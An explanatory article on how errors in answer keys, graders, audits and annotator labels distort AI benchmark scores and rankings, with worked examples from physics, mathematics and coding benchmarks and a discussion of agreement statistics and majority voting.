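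To score a model on the 220 public tasks, Patwardhan and colleagues asked another expert in the same occupation to rank the model's work and the professional's, both unlabeled. Each comparison took over an hour on average. The best model at the time, Claude Opus 4.1, won or tied in 47.6% of comparisons. Each verdict is in effect a preference label, with a human's work always one of the two options. The professional's work serves only as a comparison, so a model can surpass it, whereas no model can do better than a correct entry in MMLU's answer key.

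The experts judged style and layout as well as correctness. Opus 4.1 stood out for the appearance of its documents, and GPT-5 for accuracy, such as doing calculations correctly. Experts who cared less about layout might have ranked them differently. The comparisons were also not perfectly blind, because OpenAI's models often used em dashes and Grok occasionally referred to itself by name.

Patwardhan and colleagues measured how often two experts gave the same verdict on the same piece of work. They scored each verdict *H* as 1 if the expert preferred the model's work, 0 if the expert preferred the professional's and 0.5 for a tie, and then calculated:

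agreement = 1 − |*H*₁ − *H*₂|

If one expert prefers the model's work and the other declares a tie, their agreement is 50%. Agreement between experts averaged 70.8%. Two people who flipped coins and never declared a tie would average 50%, so the experts often disagreed. When Patwardhan and colleagues asked other experts to rate a sample of the comparisons that GPT-5 had lost, about 23% of the new ratings favored GPT-5.

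Patwardhan and colleagues also built an automated grader based on GPT-5, which agreed with the experts 65.7% of the time. That is about five points below the experts' agreement with each other, or about a quarter of the experts' margin over the 50% expected from coin-flipping. Agreement was lower on work by OpenAI's more capable models, possibly because models tend to favor their own outputs. Patwardhan and colleagues still recommend grading by human experts. Joules-to-GDP used Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite as its grader, with a rubric for each task. In a check with two other models, pairs of graders gave identical verdicts 72.3% to 77.2% of the time. This is evidence that the result doesn't depend entirely on one model, but it doesn't show whether a human expert, such as an accountant, would agree with the grades.

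### Grading against a correct key

Even on multiple-choice questions, a model can also lose points for correct work when the key is right but the grader is at fault. *The Metanym Game* (2026) tested twelve models on GPQA Diamond, with instructions to end each reply with a letter from A to D. The limit was 2,048 tokens (words or parts of words) per reply, and Gemini 3.1 Pro often reached it before giving an answer. The grader found no readable letter in 103 of the model's 198 replies and counted them as wrong. The model therefore scored 82 out of 198, or 41%, although it had chosen correctly in 86% of the replies that the grader could read. The researchers then reran the questions whose replies had been unreadable.

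Free-form answers are harder to check. One Omni-MATH problem asks for the height of a cone, and the stored answer is 1/2 + √93/6. GPT-5 gave (3 + √93)/6. The two are equal, but exact matching would mark GPT-5's answer wrong because the text differs. A symbolic checker, a program that does algebra, can show they are equal by subtracting one from the other and simplifying the result to zero. This works only if the program can parse both expressions and simplify the difference.

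In another problem, the stored answer is the sum of min(*n* + 1 − *i*, 2*i* − 1) for *i* from 1 to *n*, and GPT-5 answered *n*(*n* + 1)/3, rounded up. For *n* = 4, the sum is 1 + 3 + 2 + 1 = 7, and 20/3 rounds up to 7. Checking more values would add evidence, but would not prove that the answers always match. Two mathematicians established that they do, with the help of several language models.

Because such answers come in so many forms, many developers use a model as the grader. Omni-MATH's developers trained one for the purpose, called Omni-Judge. Ballon and colleagues compared it with GPT-5 mini on the 4,181 problems that remained after they had set aside those unsuited to a single stored answer. Both graders marked the same replies against the same key:

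| Model | Accuracy according to GPT-5 mini | Accuracy according to Omni-Judge |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 89.9% | 83.4% |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 86.9% | 87.0% |
| GPT-5 | 84.5% | 83.5% |
| DeepSeek v3.2 | 83.0% | 77.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 79.3% | 74.9% |

With GPT-5 mini as the grader, Gemini 3 Pro ranked first, three points ahead of Kimi K2 Thinking. With Omni-Judge as the grader, it ranked third, more than three points behind Kimi and almost level with GPT-5. The choice of grader matters most on difficult problems. On the hardest quarter of the problems, Omni-Judge scored Gemini 12 points lower than GPT-5 mini did, and Kimi about 4 points higher.

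To see which grader was right, two mathematicians examined 100 of the 338 GPT-5 answers on which the graders disagreed. In the 84 cases where neither the problem nor its key was faulty, Omni-Judge was wrong 81 times (96.4%), mostly because it misjudged whether two expressions were equal. This is not Omni-Judge's overall error rate, because the graders disagreed on only about 8% of GPT-5's answers. The check also can't detect answers that both graders graded incorrectly.

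GPT-5's score barely depends on the grader, but this is mostly luck, because the graders' disagreements nearly cancel out. Omni-Judge and GPT-5 mini disagree on 338 answers, yet their scores differ by only one percentage point, or about 42 answers. Omni-Judge must therefore have rejected roughly 190 answers that GPT-5 mini accepted, and accepted roughly 150 that GPT-5 mini rejected.

A better grader can also make an error in the key more damaging. One problem asks for all pairs of positive integers (*m*, *n*) for which *mn* − 1 divides *m*² + *n*². The stored answer lists four pairs, but there are infinitely many, including (9, 2), since 17 divides 85. GPT-5 gave the complete answer. GPT-5 mini, the better grader, was instructed to treat the key as correct, so it marked GPT-5's answer wrong for differing from the key. Omni-Judge marked the answer right, but only because it misclassified the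 two answers as equivalent.

### Proofs that a program can check

A mathematical proof can be checked without a stored answer. In the proof checker Lean, a person or a model writes both the theorem and its proof in a formal language, and the program checks that every step follows from the rules of logic and the definitions. A theorem can have many proofs, and Lean accepts any valid one, so nobody has to judge whether a proof resembles a reference solution. A benchmark could store the theorem's formal statement instead of an answer like "Proven". The method also works for theorems that nobody has proved before.

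Someone still has to decide whether the formal statement matches the intended claim. In ordinary arithmetic, if you subtract *b* from *a* and then add *b*, you get *a* back. This is false for natural numbers in Lean, where subtraction stops at zero, so 3 − 5 is 0 and 3 − 5 + 5 is 5. Lean would correctly accept a proof that the formal version is false, and a benchmark that used this version would reward a model for refuting a claim that is true as intended. A formal statement can also contain contradictory assumptions. If a theorem assumes that a number is both even and odd, any conclusion follows, and Lean will accept a very short proof of a result that looks impressive.

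To rule out such mistakes, a mathematician has to read the formal statement and the definitions it uses and compare them with the original problem. This is usually much less work than checking a long proof by hand, but it requires understanding the intended problem.

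## When the answer key is wrong

Readers of a benchmark score usually assume that a lost point is the model's mistake. Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026) tested this assumption in *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, because leading models scored poorly on physics benchmarks while physicists found them very capable in practice. They gave OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Sol 502 questions from four benchmarks, and it earned no credit on 250, in some cases after five attempts. Physics PhD students reviewed these failures and attributed 12 (4.8%) to the model, 143 to a faulty question or stored answer, and 95 to the grader rejecting a correct answer.

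### Four kinds of fault

Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), a set of 2,500 very hard questions written by experts in many fields, includes a physics question whose stored answer is wrong. The question describes the angles between four stars as two observers see them, and asks for the ratio of 1 − cos *θ* for two of these angles. The stored answer is −√2, and GPT-5.6-Sol answered 2 − √2. Since 1 − cos *θ* is never negative, the ratio can't be negative either. A reviewer found that the algebra in the worked solution was correct but the last line had an arithmetic mistake.

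Other questions are ambiguous. In UGPhysics, an undergraduate benchmark, one question is whether a particle that a spring-like force pulls back to equilibrium against friction can return more quickly if the friction is below a certain critical value. The stored answer is no, and the model answered yes. With weak friction, the particle can reach equilibrium sooner but then swings past it. The stored answer makes sense only if "return" means returning without overshooting, which the question doesn't specify.

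A clear question can also omit an assumption that the answer depends on. One problem in CritPt, a benchmark of research-level physics, is to find the lowest energy of a system of interacting spins. Physicists commonly describe spins with either of two sets of operators, and the operators in one set are half as large as those in the other. The problem doesn't specify which set to use, and because each term in the energy is a product of two operators, the choice changes the answer by a factor of four. An expert fixed the problem by adding the formula for the energy.

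The last kind is a grader error. One PHYBench problem is to find the tension in a rope tied around three balls, each of weight *P*, with a fourth ball on top. The stored answer is √6*P*/18, and GPT-5.6-Sol gave *P*/(3√6). The two are equal, because multiplying the top and bottom of the model's answer by √6 gives the stored one. The grader scores an answer by how many edits would turn its expression into the stored expression, and it gave this answer a score of zero.

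The kind of fault determines the repair. Correcting the key fixes the question about the stars, but the rope question needs only a new grader. Reviewers don't always agree on what was at fault. Two students reviewed 196 of the 250 cases independently of each other, and they chose different categories for 56 of them (28.6%). In 34 of these disagreements, one student blamed the question or key and the other blamed the grader, so neither blamed the model. In the other 22 (11% of the 196), they disagreed about whether the model was at fault. The students might have disagreed more if they hadn't all seen a preliminary review written by an AI model.

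### What errors do to a score

The effect on a score follows from three quantities. Let *r* be the share of flawed items in a benchmark, *a* the model's accuracy on the sound items, and *b* the rate at which its answers match the key on the flawed ones. Then:

score = (1 − *r*)*a* + *rb*

Take a benchmark with 10% flawed items and a model that gets 98% of the sound items right and matches the key on 5% of the flawed ones. Its score is 0.90 × 0.98 + 0.10 × 0.05 = 0.887, or 88.7%. It has lost 11.3 points, and 0.10 × 0.95 = 9.5 of them are on flawed items. About 84% of its apparent failures therefore come from the key. The same key does much less damage to the picture of a weaker model:

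| Accuracy on sound items | Score | Share of failures on flawed items |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 45.5% | 17% |
| 80% | 72.5% | 35% |
| 98% | 88.7% | 84% |
| 100% | 90.5% | 100% |

The number of flawed items is the same in every row. As models improve, they fail fewer of the sound items, so the flawed ones make up a growing share of the remaining failures. An answer key that was good enough when models scored 50% can hide most of the remaining progress once they approach 90%.

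The table also shows why auditing only failed items overstates a benchmark's error rate. An auditor who read only the 98% model's failures would find that 84% of them were flawed, although the benchmark's error rate is 10%. In a real case, Ansari and colleagues drew 100 UGPhysics questions at random, and GPT-5.6-Sol failed 22. Of these, 18 had a faulty question or key, which is 82% of the failures but 18% of the sample. The true share could be higher than 18%, because nobody reviewed the 78 answers that the grader had accepted, and a model can match a wrong key.

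Whether errors in the answer key change a ranking depends mostly on *b*, the rate at which each model matches the flawed keys. If *r* is the share of flawed items and *a* is a model's accuracy on the sound ones, the gap between two models' scores is (1 − *r*)(*a*₁ − *a*₂) + *r*(*b*₁ − *b*₂). If both models match flawed keys equally often, the second term is zero, and the errors narrow the gap without changing the order. But if 10% of items are flawed, a one-point lead on the sound items disappears when the other model matches flawed keys nine points more often. This can easily happen if that model saw the test during training, makes the same mistake as whoever wrote the key, or happens to write formulas in the form the grader accepts.

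In the physics study, the order changed on some benchmarks and not on others. Each model answered each question four times (five for the original CritPt scores), and the table gives average accuracy before and after the corrections:

| Benchmark | GPT-5.6-Sol | Claude Fable 5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| PHYBench | 26.5% → 90.2% | 39.5% → 87.6% | 46.5% → 89.9% |
| UGPhysics | 83.0% → 92.1% | 78.3% → 87.8% | 86.5% → 90.9% |
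| PRISM-Physics | 13.0% → 94.6% | 7.5% → 84.8% | 11.3% → 87.8% |
| HLE-Physics | 47.3% → 78.7% | 47.0% → 75.7% | 41.0% → 64.9% |
| CMT-Benchmark | 61.0% → 87.2% | 53.5% → 85.2% | 50.5% → 78.1% |
| CritPt | 32.3% → 87.5% | 28.6% → 78.2% | 17.7% → 54.6% |

On PHYBench, GPT-5.6-Sol went from last to first. The reviewers blamed the grader for 40 of the model's 56 rejected answers, so its 20-point deficit to Gemini probably had more to do with notation than with physics. It now leads Gemini by one answer out of 348. On UGPhysics, the top two models changed places. The order of these three models stayed the same on the other four benchmarks, but Kimi K3, an open-weight model, fell from first to third on CMT-Benchmark, a test of condensed matter theory. It had led GPT-5.6-Sol by one answer out of 200.

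The corrected rankings favor GPT-5.6-Sol on the first four benchmarks in the table, because Ansari and colleagues removed flawed questions there only if GPT-5.6-Sol had failed them. If GPT-5.6-Sol matched a faulty key and Gemini didn't, the question stayed in and still counted against Gemini. This bias can't fully explain why GPT-5.6-Sol ranks first on all six corrected benchmarks, because it also leads on CMT-Benchmark and CritPt, where the experts chose questions regardless of which ones a model had failed. But on those two benchmarks, as on HLE-Physics, Gemini didn't have the tools that the other two models could use.

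### How many errors auditors have found

FrontierMath is a benchmark of original mathematics problems that take specialists hours or days to solve. Epoch AI, a research organization, developed it with funding from OpenAI. By the time Besiroglu, Glazer and Falkman Olsson (2024) announced it in *FrontierMath*, mathematicians had reviewed every problem, and second reviews of a random sample had found errors in about 1 in 20. In May 2026, Epoch AI announced on its *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* page that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. After a human review, Epoch AI corrected 135 of 350 problems and removed 12, a total of 42%, according to the June 12 changelog entry for *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)*.

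The most likely reason the early estimate was so much lower is that the second reviewers missed most of the errors, since checking such a problem properly can take as long as solving it. Epoch AI also added problems after 2024, and the 42% may include errors that were less than fatal. The bias that comes from auditing failures can't explain the difference, because the early estimate came from a random sample. Epoch AI corrected or removed a similar share of problems in the top tier of difficulty (19 of 50, or 38%) and in the rest of the benchmark (128 of 300, or 43%).

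Besiroglu and colleagues designed the problems so that a guess would succeed less than 1% of the time, which makes *b* very small when the stored answer is wrong. If all 147 faulty problems had wrong answers, a perfect mathematician would have scored about 58% on the original version. The changelog gives the number of corrections but no comparison of rankings before and after.

SWE-bench Verified is OpenAI's selection of 500 programming tasks. OpenAI audited the 138 that o3, one of its older models, had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six software engineers reviewed each task, and another team rechecked every problem they reported. According to OpenAI, 82 of the 138 tasks (59.4%) had serious faults in the tests or the description. That is 16.4% of the benchmark if the other 362 tasks are sound, which this audit didn't check.

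In 35.5% of the audited tasks, the tests required details that a correct solution doesn't need, like the function name in the Pylint task. In another 18.8%, they checked for things the description didn't mention. For example, one programmer fixed three bugs in a SymPy function that finds roots in modular arithmetic. The task describes only one of them, but the tests cover all three, so models often failed after fixing only the one described.

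If no model could pass those 82 tasks, the highest possible score would be 83.6%, and the best model had already reached 80.9%. But some models passed such tasks. GPT-5.2 solved 31 that OpenAI considered almost impossible, worth 6.2 points. One of them requires a parameter called `edit_only`, which the task description doesn't clearly ask for. In its reasoning, GPT-5.2 recalled that Django, the software in question, had added this parameter around version 4.1. This knowledge raised *b*, and therefore the score, without making the model better at programming.

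OpenAI withdrew its recommendation of SWE-Bench Pro after an audit of the benchmark. An automated filter first checked all 731 public tasks and flagged 286 for closer review. AI agents inspected the flagged tasks and ran their tests, and a researcher who read the agents' summaries judged 200 tasks (27.4%) to be broken. Separately, five engineers reviewed each task and found 249 (34.1%) broken. Both percentages are out of all 731 public tasks, so they don't have the bias of the 59.4% figure, though the filter may have missed some broken tasks.

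The best score on SWE-Bench Pro had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. If 30% of the tasks are broken, a model that solved every sound task and no broken one would score 70%. To reach 80.3%, a model must pass at least a third of the broken tasks. It might do this by guessing the hidden requirement or reproducing the original code from its training data. Tests can also be too weak and accept incomplete solutions. OpenAI's engineers considered weak tests the most common problem in 9.4% of the benchmark. Weak tests raise scores, so correcting them could make models look worse.

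OpenAI didn't re-rank models on either benchmark, but Wang, Bianchi and colleagues (2026) did something similar in *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models*. They had Claude Opus 4.7 inspect tasks from 168 benchmarks. Dropping the tasks it flagged changed the order of models and raised the average score on SWE-bench Verified by 9.9%. When they also dropped tasks with minor faults, scores rose by an average of 10.5% across five benchmarks, including SWE-bench Verified and SWE-Bench Pro.

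HLE has had the most detailed revision. Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *HLE-Verified*, examined all 2,500 questions, whether or not models had failed them. Outside experts judged the question, the answer and the explanation separately, several models made eight attempts at each question, and a team of in-house experts made the final decision. They accepted 668 questions as published. Two independent teams proposed corrections to the questions that seemed repairable, and the in-house experts chose or combined these corrections to produce 1,143 revised questions. The other 689 remain unresolved, for instance because experts disagreed or nobody available had the right expertise.

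Zhai and colleagues' figure of 73% overstates how much of HLE was wrong, because it includes formatting errors and faults in the explanations, which don't affect the score if the final answer is right. The change in models' scores after the revision is better evidence of how much was wrong. Eight models gained an average of 7 to 10 points on the revised benchmark, and 30 to 40 points on questions where the text or the answer had been wrong. If most of the overall gain came from those questions, they make up roughly a quarter of the test. Average gains don't show whether the models' ranking changed. Ansari and colleagues corrected the physics questions separately, and their three main models kept the same order even after 86 of the 202 questions were removed.

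Zhai and colleagues work at Alibaba, which develops the Qwen models. OpenAI audited benchmarks on which it reports its own results. Both groups had an interest in the scores when they decided which questions were unfair, so it helps that Zhai and colleagues published the revised questions and the reason for each change.

### Finding errors from the pattern of answers

Because expert review is slow, researchers have looked for ways to decide which questions experts should read first. One method comes from *item response theory*, which psychologists developed to analyze exams. It treats each model as a student and uses which questions each model got right to estimate the models' ability and the questions' properties. Stronger models choose the stored answer more often than weaker ones when a question is sound, but less often when the stored answer is wrong.

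Land and Bikel (2026), in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, expressed this as a curve for each question:

P(model matches the key) = *c* + (*d* − *c*) / (1 + e^(−*k*(*θ* − *h*)))

Here *θ* is the model's ability, *h* is the question's difficulty and *k* is how sharply the question separates weak models from strong ones. A very weak model matches the key with probability *c*, and a very strong one with probability *d*. For a question with four options, *c* might be 0.25, the chance of matching the key by guessing. If *k* is 2, *h* is 0 (the ability of an average model) and *d* is 1, an average model matches the key 62.5% of the time, and a model two standard deviations above average does so 98.7% of the time. If *d* is 0 instead, these rates fall to 12.5% and below 1%.

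Land and Bikel first estimated each model's ability from questions that behaved normally, then kept those estimates fixed. They fitted every question's curve twice, once with *d* = 1 and once with *d* = 0, and flagged the question if the curve with *d* = 0 fit the models' answers better. This separates a wrong key from a question that is merely hard. On a hard question, most models fail but the best ones start to succeed, so *d* = 1 still fits better.

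They applied the method to 114 models and seven benchmarks, four of which test how well models judge other models' replies. They flagged 874 of the 19,164 items, or about 5%. The rate was below 1% for mathematics questions from the MATH dataset, but 32% for one set of chat comparisons in which developers had paired a short, correct reply with a detailed reply containing planted errors. Many models apparently preferred the detailed reply. Another flagged item asks about business etiquette in Japan. The reply marked as better includes the claim that women are expected to take the lead in meetings, while the other sensibly discusses hierarchy and formal titles. Some errors came from earlier datasets such as GSM8K and MMLU-Pro, from which developers had copied questions along with their wrong answers.

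To check the flags, Land and Bikel had GPT-5.4 weigh several strong models' assessments of each stored answer. It classified 95% of the 200 most suspicious items as mislabeled, excluding those it classified as a matter of opinion. It classified 81% of all 874 flagged items as either mislabeled or a matter of opinion, compared with 3% of the items the method had not flagged.

Land and Bikel's evidence on rankings is indirect. On flagged preference items, reward models typically agreed with the stored label 38% of the time. Skywork-Reward V2 Llama 8B, which ranks high on one of the benchmarks, agreed 78% of the time. In the formula for the score, this 40-point difference in *b* would be worth 4 points on a benchmark with 10% flawed items. The model's training data may have included the test items, or its developers may have tuned it too closely to such benchmarks. Land and Bikel couldn't tell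 which, because the data isn't public.

A simpler statistic can also find faulty questions. Truong, Tu and colleagues (2025), in *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks*, looked for questions that models were more likely to get right if they did worse on the rest of the test. Experts read the 50 most suspicious questions in each of nine benchmarks and confirmed faults in up to 84% of them. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, they found 16 faulty questions that an earlier revision had missed. On one of these, the grader accepted "$7" but rejected "$7.00".

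The largest change in ranking also comes from GSM8K. Truong and colleagues report that DeepSeek-R1 ranked third from the bottom before the earlier revision and second from the top after it, although only about 5% of the questions were invalid. A few invalid questions can determine the ranking when most models answer nearly all the valid ones correctly.

### Models as auditors of their own tests

Most of these audits use strong models to find errors in tests that measure strong models. If the best models share a misconception, they will all contradict a correct key, and an auditor who trusts them will replace the right answer with a wrong one. The models' scores then go up because the key now contains their mistake. Land and Bikel acknowledge that response patterns can't rule this out. Strong models may all choose the same tempting wrong answer while weak models sometimes guess the right one,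 which produces a curve just like that of a wrong key. Land and Bikel's 95% figure can't rule it out either, since it depends on GPT-5.4's judgement. Removing GPT-5.4 from the 114 models barely changed the list of suspicious items, but the other models could have the same biases.

When models agree on an answer that contradicts the key, people who have checked have usually found the key wrong. EconoTimes' *Preprint Finds 63 Incorrect MMLU Answer Keys Among 69 Disputed Questions* (2026) describes a study by Liang Yue and Eric Vance, who gave 5,406 MMLU questions to twelve models. Of the 69 disputed questions, 63 had a wrong key, and the models' shared answer was correct in 61 cases. This strongly supports reading such questions first, but it is a poor estimate of how many errors MMLU contains. The 63 errors are 1.2% of the questions, whereas an earlier study that re-annotated MMLU questions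 found errors in 6.49%. A search for shared disagreement will miss ambiguous questions on which models split, as well as wrong keys that they match. *From Small to Large* (Nananukul and Kejriwal, 2026) used an even narrower filter for medical exam questions, flagging only those that all twelve of its models had missed and on which at least eight had given the same answer.

Wang and colleagues ran the best independent test of a model auditor. They compared Claude Opus 4.6's findings on Terminal-Bench 2, a benchmark of command-line tasks, with corrections the benchmark's maintainers had proposed without seeing those findings. The model found 14 of the 21 faults the maintainers had identified, or 17 counting partial matches. In the larger audit of 34,285 tasks, Opus 4.7 reported major faults in 25.7%. Human reviewers fully confirmed 73% of the 56 major findings they checked. If that rate held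 throughout, about 19% of the tasks would have a confirmed major fault, not counting faults the model missed. The rate of reported faults was highest for safety and alignment benchmarks, at 42.2%, and lowest for mathematics, at 13.2%. Safety benchmarks often rely on rubrics and model judges, which leave more room for grading errors than a single numerical answer does.

Human review adds the most in finding errors that don't lower a model's score, because an audit that starts from failures can't find them. On SWE-Bench Pro, the review by AI agents and a researcher found weak tests, which can pass incorrect code, in 4.1% of the benchmark, less than half the 9.4% that the engineers found. Auditors could correct for the imbalance by also reviewing a random sample of answers that the grader accepted.

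Whether reviewers form their own view before seeing the model's opinion also matters. OpenAI's engineers did so for each task before they read the automated analysis. For CritPt and CMT-Benchmark, Ansari and colleagues asked experts to outline their own approach before looking at any stored solution. The students who reviewed the 250 failures saw the AI-written review along with the question, so their verdicts are weaker evidence against a shared mistake.

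CritPt shows how hard it can be to tell what went wrong. Its official answers are secret, so the experts derived their own, using AI tools only if they verified the results. GPT-5.6-Sol then scored 82.6% on 56 of the questions as originally worded. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests models, had reported 32.3% on all 70. The choice of questions can't explain the difference, because even if every point in the 32.3% had come from those 56, the score on them would have been only about 40%. Ansari and colleagues attribute most of the gap to differences in evaluation, such as a grader that rejects correct answers. Errors in the official answers could also contribute, as could expert answers biased toward the models' answers. Anthropic corrected CritPt separately and reported 88.4% for its own Claude Fable 5.1, which makes a bias peculiar to the Yale experts less likely.

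Auditors also make ordinary programming mistakes. In *Auditing the Audit*, Li, Fan and Zhuang (2026) set out to test five safety benchmarks by changing the wording or format of questions and measuring whether two small models' scores changed. For two of the benchmarks, their program saved the format change in a place that the scoring code never read. The models therefore received the same prompts as before, and their unchanged scores could have been mistaken for evidence that the benchmarks were robust. While fixing this, they introduced another bug that set the measured effects of some changes to exactly zero, and they found it only by inspecting the raw probabilities. Neither bug would have been visible in a published table of results. This is one small case study, but it is a good reason to publish an audit's code and item-by-item verdicts along with its conclusions.

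For some mathematics, evaluators can avoid the circularity by asking for a proof that Lean can check without relying on a model's answers. Epoch AI has assembled 68 open problems that can be checked this way. Google's Formal Conjectures project had already translated 50 of them into Lean, and Epoch AI used an AI model to translate the other 18. Epoch AI's staff have reviewed those 18 translations, but they are not Lean experts and warn that some may contain errors.

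## What consistency and agreement among annotators show

Programs such as Lean can check a proof, but none can confirm that a warning about alcohol is a better reply than encouragement to drink, so evaluators usually check preference labels by collecting more of them. They can show one annotator the same item twice, which measures consistency, or show it to several annotators, which measures agreement. Both are evidence that the labels are reliable, but whether they are also evidence that a label is right depends on why the labels match.

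### Measures of agreement

*Raw agreement* is the share of items that two annotators label the same way. If two people mark the same 100 replies "safe" or "unsafe" and match on 80, their raw agreement is 80%. If they chose each label by tossing a coin, they would still match on about 50.

*Cohen's kappa*, which dates from 1960, corrects for chance:

κ = (*A* − *C*) / (1 − *C*)

*A* is the raw agreement, and *C* is the agreement expected if each annotator assigned labels at random but kept their own rates of "safe" and "unsafe". Suppose both annotators use each label half the time. By chance, they would both choose "safe" for 0.5 × 0.5 = 25% of the replies and "unsafe" for another 25%, so *C* is 0.5 and kappa is 0.3/0.5 = 0.6. If both instead choose "safe" 80% of the time, *C* rises to 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68, and kappa falls to 0.12/0.32 = 0.375, even though the annotators still match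 on 80 replies.

*Krippendorff's alpha* estimates chance agreement from everyone's labels pooled together, which matters when annotators differ in strictness. If one annotator marks 80% of the replies safe and another marks 40%, they can agree on at most 60% of them. With 60% agreement, kappa is 0.29 and alpha is about 0.17. Alpha is lower because it counts the difference in strictness as disagreement, while kappa estimates chance agreement from each annotator's own label rates. Alpha also works with any number of annotators and with missing labels, and like weighted kappa, it can give partial credit for near misses on an ordered scale.

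For numerical ratings, researchers often use the *intraclass correlation*, the share of the variance in ratings that comes from differences between items:

ICC = *V*(between items) / (*V*(between items) + *V*(within items))

If the variance between replies is 300 and the variance among different people's ratings of the same reply is 100, the intraclass correlation (ICC) is 0.75. If the same people rate more similar replies, with a between-reply variance of only 50, the ICC drops to 0.33, even though the raters are just as precise. Some versions of the ICC ignore constant differences between strict and lenient raters, so two published ICCs may not be comparable.

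*The Benefits of a Model of Annotation* (Passonneau and Carpenter, 2014) argues that high chance-corrected agreement is neither necessary nor sufficient for good labels. To see why it isn't necessary, suppose that 95% of replies are safe and that two annotators, working independently, each label 90% of the safe replies and 90% of the unsafe ones correctly. They agree on 82% of the replies. Each marks 86% as safe, so chance agreement is 76% and kappa is only 0.25. (The paper gives −0.05 for such a pair because it treats the 90% accuracy as the rate of agreement.) Each annotator's "safe" labels are right more than 99% of the time, but their "unsafe" labels are right only 32% of the time, so the low kappa is still a useful warning.

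Small samples add uncertainty. With 80 matches on 100 items, the 95% confidence interval for raw agreement runs from about 72% to 88%. If both labels are equally common, that interval corresponds to a kappa of 0.44 to 0.76, which covers most of the range people debate when setting a minimum for acceptable data. Passonneau and Carpenter also point out that projects often measure agreement on a small subset and then have one annotator label the rest, without checking that the subset is representative.

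### From many labels to one truth

An evaluator who turns five labels into a gold label by majority vote usually assumes that the majority is probably right. The argument for this has five premises:

1. Each annotator has a verdict on the item.
2. All of them answer the same question.
3. Each is right more often than not.
4. Their errors are independent.
5. There is one right verdict.

If all five hold, the conclusion follows from a theorem that the French mathematician Condorcet published in 1785. Suppose that five annotators are each right 70% of the time. The majority is right if three, four or all five of them are:

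10 × 0.7³ × 0.3² + 5 × 0.7⁴ × 0.3 + 0.7⁵ = 0.309 + 0.360 + 0.168 = 0.837

If five annotators independently choose between two answers and each is right 70% of the time, the majority is right 84% of the time. With nine annotators it is right 90% of the time, and with enough of them it is almost always right. But if each annotator is right only 40% of the time, a majority of five is right 32% of the time and a majority of nine 27%. More votes make the result worse in this case because they make the majority more likely to match the answer each annotator tends to give, which is the wrong one.

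The gain also depends on independence. If all five annotators rely on the same false fact about alcohol, they are right or wrong together, and the majority is right exactly as often as any one of them. Annotators can share errors without speaking to each other. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* explains that even secret votes are correlated if they have common causes, such as the same evidence, the same concepts or a hot room. Annotators who work alone at home may have the same guidelines and vendor training, and they all read the same confident sentence with the same invented reference.

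There may be no right verdict on the goldfish poems for the majority to find. An evaluator can supply one by defining the "right" answer as the poem that most people in some population prefer. If 70% of them prefer poem A and the evaluator picks five people at random, each has a 70% chance of giving the "right" answer, and the majority of the five will favor A 84% of the time. This definition and the random selection together guarantee the premises about competence and independence. But the conclusion is only about what the population prefers. It also requires a random sample of that population, and the people a vendor hires aren't one.

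### Does each annotator have a verdict?

An annotator can give a label without having a view. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* that many annotators have no stable preference to report, especially on questions about values. They build on two lines of older research.

In 1964, Philip Converse reported that on several issues in political surveys, people's answers to the same question at different times were only weakly correlated, which suggests that many of them had no opinion on those issues. Researchers call such answers *non-attitudes*. Jon Krosnick later wrote that people give them because they want to be cooperative or don't want to look ignorant. Answers shift considerably when a survey adds an "I don't know" option, but annotators for HelpSteer3-Preference couldn't declare a tie.

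The second line of research is about *constructed preferences*, which people form while they answer, from whatever considerations come to mind. In Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic's 1971 experiments, people chose one gamble over another but put a higher value on the one they had turned down. Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman showed that people choose differently when they read about a 90% survival rate than a 10% mortality rate. Something similar may have happened in Dsouza and Kovatchev's experiment, where some graduate students rated one reply higher but chose the other when asked directly.

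A constructed preference can still carry information because, unlike a non-attitude, it draws on values the person already holds. Someone comparing two replies to the drinker may never have thought about how frank a chatbot should be, but will use settled views about honesty and kindness to decide. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) argues on these grounds that preferences are useful evidence of the values, norms and reasons behind them, but shouldn't themselves be the target of alignment.

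#### The same item twice

Ghafouri and colleagues looked for both problems in real data from PRISM, a dataset in which people chat with language models and score the replies on a 100-point scale. They called a pair of very similar prompts from the same person inconsistent if the scores differed by at least 15 points. It is unclear how common such pairs are, because they report 136 out of 683 (19.9%) in the main text but 24,138 out of 43,933 (54.9%) in an appendix that uses the same similarity threshold. Many of the differences may also be reasonable, because a similar prompt can get a better or worse reply. Only 65 of the 136 pairs had both the same prompt and the same reply, and in 44 of these the replies also came from the same model.

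Ghafouri and colleagues read these 44 pairs and sorted them by probable cause:

| Probable cause | Pairs | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | 25 | "Hi there! How can I help you today?" in reply to "Hello", scored 10, 50 and 100 |
| Constructed preference | 14 | A neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model, scored 87 and 54 |
| Measurement artifact | 4 | A reply that only repeats the user's question, scored 47 and 1 |
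| Genuine but unsettled opinion | 1 | A reply agreeing that anyone who leads an insurrection isn't a good person, scored 63 and 85 |

The examples show that ratings of identical text can swing widely. The classification is much weaker evidence. Non-attitudes make up 57% of the table, but the table contains only inconsistent pairs, so it can't show how common non-attitudes are among annotations in general. The researchers also couldn't observe what anyone was thinking. They inferred the cause largely from the content, assuming that a greeting gives nobody a reason to prefer anything. They therefore classified all 18 pairs with generic content, such as greetings and thanks, as non-attitudes, a result that reflects their assumption more than the annotators' thinking. A person who moved the slider carelessly, or who scored the greeting relative to other replies they had just read, would have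 produced the same ratings.

#### The same request in other words

The wording test used PluriHarms, in which 100 people rate how harmful prompts are from 0 to 100. Ghafouri and colleagues found three pairs of prompts they considered equivalent. In 16.7% of 281 cases, the same person's ratings of the two prompts differed by more than 30 points. The share was 5% for two harmless questions about executives at Goldman Sachs, 22% for two questions about finding weaknesses in software, and 24% for two requests about overriding the safety systems of a nuclear reactor, which one annotator rated 100 and 0.

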